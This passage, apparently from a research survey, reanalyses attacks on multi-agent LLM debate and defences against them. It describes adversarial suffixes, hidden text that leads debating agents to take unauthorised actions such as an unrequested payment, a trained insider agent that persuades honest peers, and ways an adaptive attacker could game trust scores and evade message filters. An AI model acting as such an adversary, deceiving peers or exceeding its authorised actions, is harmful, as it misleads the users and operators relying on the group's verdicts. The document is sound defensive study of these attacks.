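Debate improved the harmful model more than revising alone did, and this improvement was larger than the damage to the harmless model. But both models ended the debate above 0.28, so anyone who could have asked the harmless model alone would have done better without the debate. The damage to the harmless model is less certain than the improvement in the harmful one, because a second, less accurate scoring tool detected the improvement but almost no damage.

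Debate could also make both members worse. When Chern and colleagues paired a neutral copy of text-davinci-003 with a harmful one, the neutral copy's score for offensive language rose from 0.20 to 0.67 and the harmful copy's from 0.67 to 0.83. These models are now mainly of historical interest, and offensive language is only a rough proxy for a wrong decision.

A year later, *Amplified Vulnerabilities* (2025) concluded that debate systems are more prone to harmful output than single models. Its attack, which rewrites the harmful request to exploit the debate, raised average harmfulness across four debate systems from 28.14% to 80.34%. The two results are compatible, because Chern and colleagues got their best results from groups with a harmless agent that could object, whereas a rewritten request presumably reaches every agent.

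### One target agent among more and more honest ones

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of group size more directly by putting one Qwen2 agent, the target of M-Spoiler's suffixes, in groups with 1 to 100 copies of Llama3. The last column of this table is a calculation of how often the attack could succeed through one exchange of messages if the target always said "safe", every agent that read its reply adopted that answer, and all the others stayed with "harmful".

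| Agents | GCG | M-Spoiler | Conversions needed | Limit for one exchange |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 72.9% | 96.5% | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 54.9% | 64.6% | 1 of 2 | 75% |
| 4 | 39.6% | 54.9% | 2 of 3 | 26% |
| 6 | 30.6% | 35.4% | 3 of 5 | 6% |
| 11 | 14.6% | 22.2% | 5 of 10 | 0.2% |
| 21 | 9.8% | 13.9% | 10 of 20 | almost 0 |
| 51 | 8.2% | 11.3% | 25 of 50 | almost 0 |
| 101 | 6.2% | 9.4% | 50 of 100 | almost 0 |

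Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to stronger majority voting, but voting can't explain the drop from two agents to three. Two agents have to agree unanimously, while larger groups decide by majority, so the attacker needs to convert only one agent in a group of either size. With three agents, it has two to try, so its success rate should have risen, but it fell by 32 points.

The likely reason is that each agent reads one randomly chosen peer's reply. Llama3 always reads the target's reply in a pair, but only half the time in a group of three and one time in a hundred in a group of 101. The opinion models predict a similar decline when honest agents spread their attention over more peers. A test in which every agent read every reply would show how much of the protection comes from the extra votes.

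The success rate also falls much more slowly than the calculated limits in the last column. More rounds of messages would raise those limits, but probably not enough to explain a 22% success rate among eleven agents. The suffix must have misled some copies of Llama3 directly, as it most likely did in the largest group.

This would explain why the rate levels off. If each copy says "safe" with some probability, independently of the others, a very large group nearly always returns whichever answer is more likely for a single copy. For roughly one request in ten, the suffix may make "safe" the more likely answer, and then adding copies doesn't help. Copies of one model can correct each other's random mistakes, but they share their systematic ones. (The paper gives no rates without an attack for these larger groups, but the pair of Qwen2 and Llama3 never agreed on "safe" without a suffix.)

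### Which models are in the group

Different models share fewer mistakes, and the choice of models mattered at least as much as the size of the group. In groups of three, M-Spoiler succeeded in 64.6% of trials when Qwen2's partners were Llama3 and Llama2, 37.3% with Llama3 and Guanaco, and 7.1% with Guanaco and Vicuna. The success rate against that last group was about as low as against the group of 101. A group of six different models gave the attacker's answer in 13.7% of trials, compared with 35.4% for a group of Qwen2 and five copies of Llama3.

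The group with Llama3 and Guanaco is also evidence that messages matter. Without Guanaco, Qwen2 and Llama3 nearly always agreed on "safe". They have two of the three votes, so Guanaco's vote alone couldn't have stopped the attack. Guanaco's messages must have steered one of them away from the wrong answer, or its presence must have made Llama3 read the target's reply less often.

Liu and colleagues don't report how often the suffix misleads a single Qwen2 agent. But it misled nearly every pair of Qwen2 agents, so it would presumably mislead a single one almost every time. Most of the groups were much harder to mislead than that. A single Vicuna might have been as hard to mislead as those groups, but only while the attacker was optimising against another model. A mixed group helps because an attacker who knows one member can't easily find a suffix that works on the rest.

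### The same share of target agents

Liu and colleagues also found that a larger group was easier to mislead in one test. They optimised the suffix on Llama2 and kept Llama2 at one third of the group, with Llama3 and Vicuna making up the rest. M-Spoiler's success rate rose from 57.5% with three agents to 72.5% with fifteen, and GCG's rose from 52.5% to 57.5%. They call this amplification and describe the attack as more infectious in the larger group.

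Five of the fifteen agents run the model the attacker optimised against, and a suffix that works on one of them will probably work on all five, so the attack no longer depends on a single agent. A majority is eight votes, so the attacker then needs only three of the other ten agents (30%). In the group of three, it needs one of the other two (50%).

The arithmetic could account for the whole increase. Suppose every Llama2 agent says "safe" and each of the other agents independently does so with the same probability. A success rate of 57.5% in the small group then implies a probability of about 35%, which predicts a success rate of 73% in the large group, almost exactly what M-Spoiler achieved. The same calculation predicts 65% for GCG, somewhat more than it achieved. The error therefore need not have spread from agent to agent to produce these results.

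GCG's success rates in larger groups are also hard to reconcile with its rates in pairs. Its Llama2 suffixes succeeded in 12.9% of debates with Llama3 and 6.4% of debates with Vicuna, but in 52.5% of debates with both.

### Wrong answers and unauthorised actions

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different Liu) has the most detailed comparison of single agents and debates. In its debates, five GPT-4o agents answer separately, read each other's answers, reasons and evidence, and revise once. Another copy of GPT-4o, the orchestrator, then reads the final replies and decides, but it doesn't have to follow the majority. The agents can search documents and read files, but only the orchestrator can change anything, for example by sending an email or making a payment.

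The benchmark has 356 tasks: 200 questions, 100 harmful requests and 56 office, travel and banking tasks. For wrong answers, Liu, Zhang and colleagues count only tasks that the same system got right without an attack. They publish the debate rates and the ratios to a single agent, from which one can calculate the single-agent rates:

| Attack and outcome | Single agent | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
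| False documents: wrong answer to a factual question | 82% | 60% |
| Altered tool descriptions: wrong answer to a factual question | 56% | 49% |
| Text hidden in a file or email: wrong result in an office task | 95% | 100% |
| Text asking for an unauthorised read: any unauthorised action | 50% | 96% |
| Text asking for an unauthorised change: any unauthorised action | 64% | 79% |

Liu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that debate absorbs attacks on answers to questions and amplifies unauthorised actions. The first claim is weaker than it looks, because the single agent always had the false documents in its database, while only three of the five debaters did. An agent picked at random from those five would have had them 60% of the time. If agents with clean databases made no new mistakes, that agent would have answered wrongly in about 49% of cases, compared with 60% for the debate. Altered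 tool descriptions allow a fairer comparison because all the agents share the tools, but the rates are consistent with a sample of only 53 questions, so the difference between the single agent and the debate would be about four questions.

One of the successes also came more from the orchestrator than from the debate. The question was which American experimental physicist won the 2022 Nobel Prize. Three agents had documents naming John Clarke, while the other two found the right answer, John Clauser. No agent changed its answer during the debate. A majority vote would have chosen Clarke, but the orchestrator judged the sources for Clarke unreliable and returned Clauser. A single agent with the same false documents answered Clarke.

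The second half of the conclusion is better supported. It is also expected, because a wrong answer has to win the final decision, while a single unauthorised action is enough for a run to count as compromised. Each additional agent that can take such an action gives the attacker another chance. If each of five agents independently carries out a hidden instruction half the time, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, close to the measured rate of 96%.

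Debate can also turn a minor breach into a serious one. In one banking task, the user wanted an address updated, but the agents also encountered a hidden instruction to read an unrelated bill. The bill contained a request to pay 98.70. At first, only two of the five agents recommended paying. After reading each other's replies, all five did, and the orchestrator sent the money. An agent working alone read the same bill but paid nothing.

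### How a verdict changes when few agents do

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also replaced the instructions of one, two or three of the five agents, so that the adversaries argued for a shared wrong answer to factual questions:

| Adversarial agents | Right verdicts that became wrong | Correct honest agents that switched to a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14.8% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 0.8% |
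| 3 | 28.3% | 3.3% |

With three adversaries, the percentages are consistent with 15 of 53 verdicts changing but only 3 of 92 agents being converted. Most of the wrong verdicts therefore can't have come from agents being converted.

Three adversaries out of five are a majority, so under a simple vote they would win every time without persuading anyone. The orchestrator prevented this in nearly three quarters of cases, and in the rest the adversaries had in effect persuaded it. The orchestrator's judgment therefore matters more than any honest debater's. When the researchers gave the orchestrator malicious instructions, the attack always succeeded.

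An honest agent can also help the attacker by becoming less certain. In one debate, the agents had to name the highest-grossing film worldwide. Both honest agents first said *Avatar*, which was right. After reading three reports in favour of *Avengers: Endgame*, they searched their documents again and called the evidence inconclusive or ambiguous. The orchestrator then returned *Endgame*, citing the agreement of the three adversaries. It isn't clear whether the conversion rate includes honest agents that stop defending the right answer without adopting the wrong one.

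Three adversaries changed only 11.3% of verdicts when each chose its own wrong answer. In the film example, all three still ended up answering *Titanic*, but the honest agents kept *Avatar* and the orchestrator agreed with them because their evidence was better.

The rates for a single adversary are less reliable. A single adversary has nobody to collude with, so the two versions of the attack should be nearly identical, but the first changed 14.8% of verdicts and the second 7.5%, a difference of about four questions. Some verdicts also vary from run to run. When the adversaries pursued another goal, such as wasting tokens, 1.9–3.8% of correct verdicts still became wrong.

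Requests for actions succeeded far more often. When three adversaries asked for an unauthorised read, every run contained an unauthorised action, and when they asked for an unauthorised change, 96% of runs did. The figure for reads may include reads by the adversaries themselves, so the figure for changes, which only the orchestrator can make, is more informative. However, 49% of runs contained an unauthorised action even when the adversaries' goal was only a wrong answer. The orchestrator sometimes saved its analysis in a file nobody had requested, which counts as unauthorised but does little harm.

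Newer models were much harder to mislead. With three adversaries sharing a wrong answer, 6.9% of verdicts became wrong when every agent and the orchestrator ran on GPT-5, and 3.3% when they ran on GPT-6 Astra. The 3.3% figure is within GPT-4o's normal variation between runs. The orchestrator changed along with the debaters, so the test can't show which of them made the difference.

### Why the trained insider persuades more agents

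The low conversion rate in MADBench seems to contradict the results of Ju and colleagues, whose single insider reduced the accuracy of honest agents from 68.9% to 25.4%. But the experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | MADBench | Trained insider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest agents | GPT-4o, with documents to search | Qwen3.5-9B, without tools; one is highly suggestible |
| Adversary | one to three GPT-4o agents following instructions | one Qwen3-4B agent trained against this group |
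| Honest replies | an answer with reasons and evidence | one to three sentences and an option letter |
| Chances to revise | one | three |
| Decision | the orchestrator weighs the reports | majority of the honest agents |

Training accounts for most of the gap. In Ju and colleagues' debates, the untrained Qwen3-4B led the group to get wrong about 11% of the answers it would otherwise have gotten right, compared with 63% for the trained insider. MADBench's adversaries used a larger model but had no such training, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues note that better-designed arguments might persuade more agents.

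The remaining gap, between about 11% and 3%, could come from any of the other differences. The measures also differ, because the first is a net loss of accuracy and the second counts individual switches. Access to documents probably matters. In the MADBench transcripts, honest agents often rejected a false claim because their searches didn't support it, whereas Ju and colleagues' agents could only judge the argument.

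The number of revisions seems less important. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues extended the debate, three adversaries changed 26.9% of verdicts with two rounds and 33.3% with three, close to the original 28.3%. GPT-4o can also be persuaded, as the unwanted payment shows. Ju and colleagues leave agents with tools and decisions by a judge to future work, so it is unknown how their insider would fare in a debate like MADBench's.

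### The insider in larger groups

Without retraining their insider, Ju and colleagues tested it in larger groups, in other networks and against other models. They ran these tests only in the consensus game, where honest agents try to agree on one number. In the debates, they varied only the questions and the wording of the prompts.

The insider reduced the share of games that ended in agreement within 20 rounds from 56.1% to 23.0% in groups with four honest agents, and from 48.7% to 22.9% in groups with eight. More time helped somewhat, but after 50 rounds 62–66% of the groups with an insider still hadn't agreed, compared with 36–48% of those without one.

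The insider's task in this game doesn't get harder as the group grows, because it wins if even one honest agent disagrees with the rest. In a majority vote, it would have to convert more agents in a larger group. Large groups also struggle to agree even when there is no adversary. In a similar game, *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) reports valid agreement in 46.6% of runs with four honest agents and 33.3% with sixteen. Results from such games are therefore weak evidence about how the insider would do in a larger debate.

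### Fewer connections

The network tests used five honest agents and allowed 20 rounds. Each agent received messages only from its direct neighbours.

| Network and insider's position | Agents it reaches | Agreement without insider | Agreement with insider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete network | 5 | 38.4% | 17.7% |
| Centre of a star | 5 | 24.1% | 1.8% |
| Ring | 2 | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| Middle of a line | 2 | 12.9% | 2.5% |
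| End of a line | 1 | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| Edge of a star | 1 | 80.4% | 88.1% |

On the ring and in the middle of the line, where the insider reaches only two agents, it lowers agreement by 9 or 10 points instead of 21 or 22. Ju and colleagues conclude that it has less effect in these positions. But agreement in both networks was already low without the insider, which eliminated more than four fifths of it, compared with about half in the complete network. In the middle of the line, as at the centre of the star, the insider also controls all communication between the agents it separates.

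An insider with one neighbour, at the end of a line or the edge of a star, did no measurable harm. The line result is uninformative because the honest agents there almost never agreed anyway. In the star, the insider's one neighbour was an agent instructed to be stubborn, so the test can't separate the effect of having few connections from the effect of having a stubborn neighbour. In the debates of Abedini and colleagues, an adversary at the edge of a star still converted some honest agents.

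### Other models

Ju and colleagues had trained the insider against a simulation of Qwen3.5-9B. They then tested it on groups of three honest agents that ran on other models:

| Honest agents' model | No insider | Untrained adversary | Trained insider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8% | 49.8% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.5% | 43.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.6% | 43.2% | 26.9% |
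| Mistral-7B | 93.6% | 59.4% | 47.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 92.1% | 56.1% | 28.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94.1% | 78.5% | 75.3% |

The trained insider reduced the share of games that ended in agreement more than any other tested attack on four of the six models. In both the Qwen2.5 and the Mistral family, the larger model was easier to disrupt. A high rate of agreement without an attack didn't predict resistance to one.

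The attack failed most clearly against Gemma. The insider lowered agreement by 19 points, but an adversary that declared random positions lowered it by 16, and reinforcement learning added nothing to the insider's effect. Any erratic member would probably have caused most of the insider's 19-point drop. Gemma may be hard to manipulate in this game, or it may respond differently from the model the insider had practised on. Training a new insider on Gemma's transcripts would help to show which explanation is right.

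One result suggests that adding copies of the same honest model wouldn't protect a debating group much. Without an attack, Ju and colleagues' three honest agents had an average accuracy of 68.9%, and their majority was right in 69.1% of debates. If their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right in 77%. Under attack, the average was 25.4% and the majority's accuracy was 25.6%, where independent mistakes would have given 16%. The honest agents were mostly right or wrong together by the end of a debate, so extra copies would add votes but few independent opinions. They could still help by giving each agent more right answers to read before the insider has converted anyone.

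## Which defences reduce one agent's influence?

The designers of a debate can screen the question before any agent reads it, filter the messages between agents, change how much each agent's contribution counts, or train the honest agents to resist manipulation. Each defence can also do harm when there is no attack, because agents use the same messages to correct each other's mistakes.

### Screening the input

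GCG suffixes are mostly gibberish, so a filter can look for text that a language model finds improbable. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/100, the perplexity would be 100.

Liu and colleagues found that the plain AdvBench requests had perplexities between about 5.6 and 320. With a GCG-based M-Spoiler suffix attached, most were above 6,000. A perplexity filter with a threshold of 350 therefore blocks most of these attacks and none of the plain requests. But prompts from the genetic AutoDAN method had perplexities of 12 to 270, so the filter lets them through. M-Spoiler was on average about as successful with AutoDAN as with GCG, so an attacker can switch methods with almost no loss of success.

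The threshold also suits only short English requests like those in AdvBench. Code, tables or lists of names might exceed it even when they contain no attack. In a long document, the filter can miss an attack because it averages over the whole text. If an attacker appends a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 100,000 to a 500-token document with a perplexity of 20, the combined text has a perplexity of only about 28. A filter could score short passages separately, but their perplexity varies more, so this would probably raise more false alarms.

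Perplexity filtering does not help against a fluent adversary. Ju and colleagues trained their insider with a penalty on messages whose average log-probability fell below −4 per token, which corresponds to a perplexity above about 55. They added the penalty to keep the messages readable, but it also keeps their perplexity far below a filter threshold of 350.

Liu and colleagues also had each agent check its own answer before the debate began, but this lowered M-Spoiler's average success rate across six partner models only from 49.3% to 46.6%. The rate fell from 96.5% to 85.4% with Llama3 as the partner and from 20.1% to 12.5% with Mistral, rose from 7.6% to 15.0% with Vicuna, and changed by less than 4 points with the other three. The small average effect isn't surprising, because the target agent still has the suffix in its prompt when it checks its answer, and that suffix was optimised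 to make the agent keep its answer when challenged.

### What Byzantine fault tolerance guarantees

Several defences for groups of language models come from research on computer networks with faulty members. A member with a Byzantine fault can behave in any way, including telling different members different things. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved in the early 1980s that, without digital signatures, a network can tolerate F such members only if it has at least 3F + 1 members in total. In a network of three, an honest member that hears contradictory accounts from the other two can't tell which is lying.

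The debates of Ju and colleagues have four members, including one adversary, so they meet this minimum exactly. The insider still won most of them because the classical guarantee ensures only that all honest members reach the same decision, and that if they all start with the same value, they decide on that value. It doesn't ensure that the decision is correct, and honest members who start with different values may settle on a wrong one.

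The guarantee also assumes that honest members carry out a fixed program, whatever the messages contain. A language model that has accepted a false derivation is still following its instructions, but it now argues for the attacker's answer. If the attacker in a group of four persuades one other member, two members are spreading the wrong answer, and the bound allows for only one.

Much of the work in classical protocols goes into handling adversaries that tell different agents different things. Debate software can easily prevent this by sending every agent the same copy of each message. A majority vote on the agents' first answers is then enough to preserve a right answer that all the honest agents share, as long as they outnumber the adversaries. But voting on first answers gives up the benefit of discussion, which raised accuracy in Du and colleagues' arithmetic test.

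### Three ways to filter messages

Ju and colleagues adapted three methods derived from this research and tested them against their insider. All three control which messages an honest agent reads but don't restrict how it answers.

The first, W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced), comes from control theory, where it lets machines agree on a number. Each machine discards up to F received values above its own and up to F below, starting with the most extreme, and averages the rest with its own value. Suppose F is 1, three honest machines hold 8, 9 and 10, and a faulty one reports 20. The machine at 9 discards 20 and 8 and moves to 9.5, the average of 9 and 10. The other two move to 9 and 9.5. If the faulty machine reports a less extreme number, the others may include it, but it can't pull them outside the range of the honest values.

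Multiple-choice options have no order, so there is no extreme value to discard. In the debates, each honest agent instead ignores the dissenting peer whose answer has the least support among the replies it received.

CP-WBFT filters by confidence. In the original method, agents with low confidence revise their answers using those of more confident neighbours, and the system then returns the answer with the highest average confidence. Ju and colleagues calculate confidence from the probability that an agent's model gave to the option it declared, because an adversary reporting its own confidence could claim to be certain. Their version has each honest agent ignore peers that are less confident than itself, and omits the final confidence-based choice of an answer.

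In SAC (self-anchored consensus), a language model rates the reliability of each reply an agent reads, as well as the agent's own reply. The agent then ignores the lowest-rated peer if that peer's rating is lower than the agent's own.

The table gives the results for the debates and for the game in which agents try to gather at one number.

| Defence | Honest agents' accuracy in debates: no attack → trained insider | Games ending in agreement: no attack → trained insider |
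| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.9% → 25.4% | 45.8% → 14.0% |
| W-MSR | 68.4% → 46.1% | not measured → 23.3% |
| CP-WBFT | 67.9% → 32.3% | 71.5% → 13.8% |
| SAC | 68.3% → 36.8% | 25.1% → 13.7% |

In the debates, the filters reduced accuracy by at most one point when nobody attacked. W-MSR recovered almost half of the accuracy lost to the insider, SAC about a quarter and CP-WBFT about a sixth.

### Why the filters let persuasive messages through

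W-MSR works on numbers because honest machines only average the values they receive, so a value that gets past the filter has a limited effect. But a language model can switch completely to the attacker's answer after reading one false argument.

W-MSR should work best while the insider is alone, because the insider's answer then has little support. But if one honest agent adopts that answer, or reaches it by mistake, the others receive two messages supporting it and can discard only one. Filtering by support can also suppress a lone agent that is right. In the cube problem of Du and colleagues, it might have removed the answer of the one correct agent, which went on to persuade the others. In the debates of Ju and colleagues, filtering lowered accuracy only slightly when there was no attack, which suggests that this problem rarely mattered there.

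CP-WBFT did worst, although it should have had an advantage. The software fixes the insider's answer in advance, and Ju and colleagues note that the insider's model typically gives that answer a low probability, which is what this filter is designed to detect. Perhaps the honest agents were often just as unsure of their own answers. Honest agents that the insider has converted may also be quite confident, in which case the filter passes on their messages. To use CP-WBFT in practice, defenders would also need the token probabilities of every member's model, including the attacker's.

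SAC depends on a language model being able to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one, which the honest agents failed to do. Once an agent has adopted the wrong answer, SAC has it judge its peers against the rating of its own reply, so it may start to ignore a peer that is right and keep the wrong answer.

The game shows that a filter's drawbacks depend on the task. SAC reduced agreement from 45.8% to 25.1% without an attack, and it required twelve ratings per round on top of the three honest agents' replies. CP-WBFT raised agreement to 71.5% without an attack but made no difference against the trained insider. W-MSR raised agreement from 30.4% to 66.1% against an adversary that declared random positions, which is higher than in undefended games with no adversary. Against the trained insider, it added only 9 points. A defence that works against crude adversaries may therefore do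 little against an optimised one.

These results apply to the adapted versions, and Ju and colleagues don't assume that the original methods' guarantees carry over. CP-WBFT in particular might do better in debates if its final stage were included.

Another option is to find the adversary and exclude it. Ju and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B, the model behind their honest agents, to read each finished debate and name the adversary, if there was one. It identified the insider in 13.0% of its debates and P-RL, the strongest rival persuader, in 58.7%. In debates without an adversary, it named an honest agent 20.5% of the time, so excluding whichever agent it named would have removed honest members too. A different or stronger model might do better.

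### Trust based on past answers

A system can rate agents by their record instead of judging their arguments. In the trust defence of Abedini and colleagues, the system's owner occasionally asks questions with known answers and gives each agent a trust score based on its answer before any discussion. The software shows this score next to the agent's messages. Honest agents have instructions to weight each answer by the trust scores of its supporters and to follow trusted peers rather than the simple majority. In the opinion models, this lowers the weight w on the adversary without making the honest agents more stubborn.

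The trust-score defence was tested in three versions. In the warm-up version, the agents answer ten questions before the debates, and each agent's trust score is its accuracy squared, so an agent with 80% accuracy gets 0.64. The scores then stay fixed. In the continuous version, all agents start with a score of 0.5, and the owner updates the scores on a random 20% of the questions during the debates. The third version combines the two.

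They also tested an attacker that knows about the warm-up, answers the warm-up questions correctly and then lies. The table gives the share of initially correct honest agents that ended with a wrong answer.

| Attacker and defence | Ministral-3-14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary attacker, no defence | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
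| Ordinary attacker, continuous updates | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Ordinary attacker, warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Adaptive attacker, warm-up | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Adaptive attacker, warm-up and updates | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

The warm-up worked very well against the ordinary attacker, but against the adaptive one it was far worse than no defence, because the scores led honest agents to trust the attacker. Adding continuous updates brought the rates down again, but for three of the five models the rates stayed higher than with no defence. Abedini and colleagues' conclusion that trust dynamics "hold under adaptive attack" is therefore too strong.

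The adaptive attacker's success is surprising because the honest agents were supposed to add up the trust behind each answer. Two honest peers with trust scores of 0.64 total 1.28, more than the attacker's maximum of 1. Yet the attack converted an average of 95% of the GPT-OSS agents across three network layouts, so the rate must have been above 80% even in the complete network, where every agent hears all the others. Unless the honest agents did badly in the warm-up, they probably followed the most trusted peer and ignored the total. This attack might be much weaker if the software calculated the total itself.

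A different kind of attacker could get around even the continuous updates. The trust scores depend only on first answers, so this attacker could answer correctly at the start of every debate and argue for a wrong answer from the next round on. Its score would stay high, although it would have to explain its change of mind. Abedini and colleagues didn't test this attacker.

The defence also needs a central owner and a supply of questions that resemble the real ones and have known answers. Abedini and colleagues say it preserves cooperation, but their main results are attack success rates, which don't measure the group's accuracy when there is no attack.

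Instructing honest agents to be more persuasive reduced attack success more consistently than instructing them to be more stubborn, perhaps because it helped them compete with the adversary for attention. Ministral, the smallest model, stayed vulnerable under every instruction tested.

### Scoring each message

Feng and Pan (2025), in *SentinelNet*, avoid the need for known answers during the debate by training a model to score messages. They simulated three kinds of attack on groups of agents and collected more than 100,000 pairs of good and bad replies to the same question. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model to give the good reply a higher score, mainly by minimising

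−log σ(R(good) − R(bad))

Here R is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. The loss is 0.69 if both replies get the same score and 0.13 if the good one scores 2 higher.

Each protected agent scores every message it receives. In every round, it adds the k agents with the lowest scores to its own blacklist and ignores them for the rest of the debate. No central authority is involved, and an agent that one member ignores can still talk to the others.

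Feng and Pan tested groups of five honest and three adversarial agents. Accuracy was 97–98% without an attack. By the third round, it reached 90–94% against three simpler attacks and 83–88% against three more advanced ones. Scoring made each round about 5% longer.

The abstract calls detection near-perfect, but the measured accuracy was 85.9–92.1%. The scorer flagged 8–13% of honest agents and missed 9–14% of adversaries. These errors would matter more with a single adversary. In a group of eight with one adversary, a scorer with a 10% false-positive rate would on average flag 0.7 honest agents and fewer than 0.9 adversaries per debate, so over 40% of the flagged agents would be honest.

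A more basic problem with the blacklist rule is that it always excludes the lowest-scoring agents, even if every agent is honest. With k = 1, each protected agent would lose at least one honest peer in every debate without an attack. Feng and Pan don't report how much this reduces accuracy. Excluding only agents that score below a fixed threshold would avoid this problem, but the scores would have to be comparable across questions.

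The scorer is also a small model that has to judge arguments about questions that larger models get wrong. Feng and Pan argue that an adversary couldn't fool the scorer by imitating the style of good replies, because the scorer learned to recognise correct content. That seems optimistic for difficult questions. They discuss attackers that adapt to the scorer but don't test any.

### Writing one answer together

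Trust scores and blacklists keep the debate structure, in which each agent writes a complete reply. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) changes that structure to handle the harder case where most agents are corrupt.

A vote on final answers that treats all agents and answers alike cannot handle both a corrupt minority and a corrupt majority. Suppose five agents vote, with the honest ones choosing the right answer, A, and the corrupt ones choosing B. If the rule usually returns A when A leads 3–2, it must also usually return B when B leads 3–2, so it usually gives the wrong answer when three agents are corrupt. To do better, the group has to use the reasoning behind the answers.

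In the proposed method, the agents take turns adding a short passage to one shared answer. An honest agent can point out an error before the answer is complete, and the next agent continues from the corrected text. The group writes several such answers, with a vote at the end.

*The Consensus Trap* also gives a condition under which this should help. Let R be the minimum average amount by which an honest turn reduces the error in the text, and D the maximum amount by which a corrupt turn increases it. With two honest agents and three corrupt ones, the error falls over a full cycle of turns if 2R is greater than 3D. In a group of four with one adversary, the condition is that 3R is greater than D, so to keep the error from falling, the adversary has to do at least three times as much damage per turn as an honest agent repairs.

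The experiments used five model families, six sets of reasoning questions and groups of five agents. The method substantially improved accuracy when three or four agents were corrupt. With one or two corrupt agents, its average accuracy was comparable to that of an ordinary vote, at least when the corrupting instruction was phrased as advice. Against a lone adversary, it therefore adds little to a vote on separate answers, where the adversary can't persuade the other agents. The method added a modest delay when the agents wrote their answers in parallel.

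The corrupt agents in these tests were also fairly harmless. Each had an extra line in its prompt recommending or demanding a wrong answer, but no instruction to deceive the others. The theory assumes that a corrupt agent's next passage still depends on the reasoning already in the text, but an agent trained to defend a wrong answer might dismiss every correction. Honest agents would also continue from its passages as if they had written them, and the evidence on anchoring suggests that models tend to stick to what they appear to have said.

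### Training honest agents to keep their answers

Ju and colleagues got their best results by changing the honest agents. They ran the insider against the group and recorded what each honest agent had read in every round. For each record, they looked up the answer the same agent had given at the same point in a debate without an attack. They then had the model write at least four new replies to the attacked debate and labelled each one "consistent" if it matched the answer from the debate without an attack and "swayed" if it didn't.

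This produced 6,296 pairs of replies, one consistent and one swayed. The researchers then used DPO, which had also helped train the insider, to train the honest agents' model to prefer the consistent replies.

| Honest agents | No attack | Trained insider | P-RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 68.9% | 25.4% | 42.8% |
| After adversarial training | 71.3% | 68.8% | 68.1% |

The defence cut the insider's effect from 43.5 points to 2.5, although the agents had trained only on attacks from an earlier version of the insider. It also worked against P-RL, which Ju and colleagues hadn't used in the training, so the agents must have learned more than to recognise one insider's style.

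The method never uses the correct answers, so it doesn't require collecting them and can use questions nobody has solved. But if an agent would have been wrong without the attack, the training rewards it for staying wrong. The method also can't teach an agent to recognise a good argument.

It also requires control over the honest agents' weights, which an operator using commercial models may not have. Ju and colleagues trained and tested the agents on questions from the same collection, MMLU-Pro. The attack transferred to four other question sets, but they don't report whether the defence does.

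### Attackers that adapt

Ju and colleagues trained the insider on an undefended group and didn't retrain it when they added a filter or hardened the agents, so none of their tests includes an attacker that prepares for the defence. Such preparation can make a large difference. In the trust experiments with GPT-5 mini, the warm-up defence cut attack success from 19% to 2%, but the rate rose to 83% once the attacker knew about the warm-up.

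An insider could be optimised against each of these filters. To get past W-MSR, it could try to convert the most suggestible agent first, so that its own answer gains support. Against CP-WBFT, the attacker could train the insider's model further to make it more confident in the assigned option. The attacker could also include the ratings from SAC or SentinelNet in the insider's reward.

Adversarially trained agents might be harder to beat, because they offer no separate filter to evade. But an attacker could log debates with the new agents, build a new simulator and train a new insider on it. About 3,000 debates were enough for a good simulator of the original group. If the new insider also failed, the evidence for the defence would be much stronger. The defenders could then retrain their agents, and nobody has tested which side would gain more from repeated rounds.

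### Resisting persuasion and accepting correction

An agent that ignores false arguments may also ignore true ones. Abedini and colleagues argue that stubborn agents prevent legitimate agreement when a question is ambiguous, but they don't measure the effect on accuracy.

The best available evidence on this trade-off is that the adversarially trained agents' accuracy without an attack rose by 2.4 points. It would probably have fallen if they had become much worse at accepting corrections. The training may also teach agents to be selective about which answers they accept, rather than just stubborn. In a later round, it rewards the answer the agent gave after discussion with honest peers, which can include a correction the agent accepted from them.

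However, the honest agents in this group could rarely correct each other anyway, because they were copies of one model and tended to make the same mistakes. Corrections can matter more in mixed groups. Nilayam and colleagues found that a stronger honest outsider greatly raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B agents, and agents that had learned to keep their answers might miss most of that gain. The training could also prevent some corrections without lowering overall accuracy, if it prevented a larger number of harmful changes.

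Filtering also has mixed effects. In the number game without an attack, SAC made agreement much less common and CP-WBFT made it more common, so limiting what agents read doesn't always stop them from agreeing. But agreeing on a number doesn't show that agents can correct a mistake.

A direct test would give hardened agents questions they had answered wrongly, along with a stronger model's sound argument for the right answer. Comparing how often they and the original agents switch to the right answer would measure how much the training makes agents resist valid corrections. If the effect were large, one could add such cases to the training data and reward the agents for accepting the correction. This would require questions with known answers, which the current method doesn't need.
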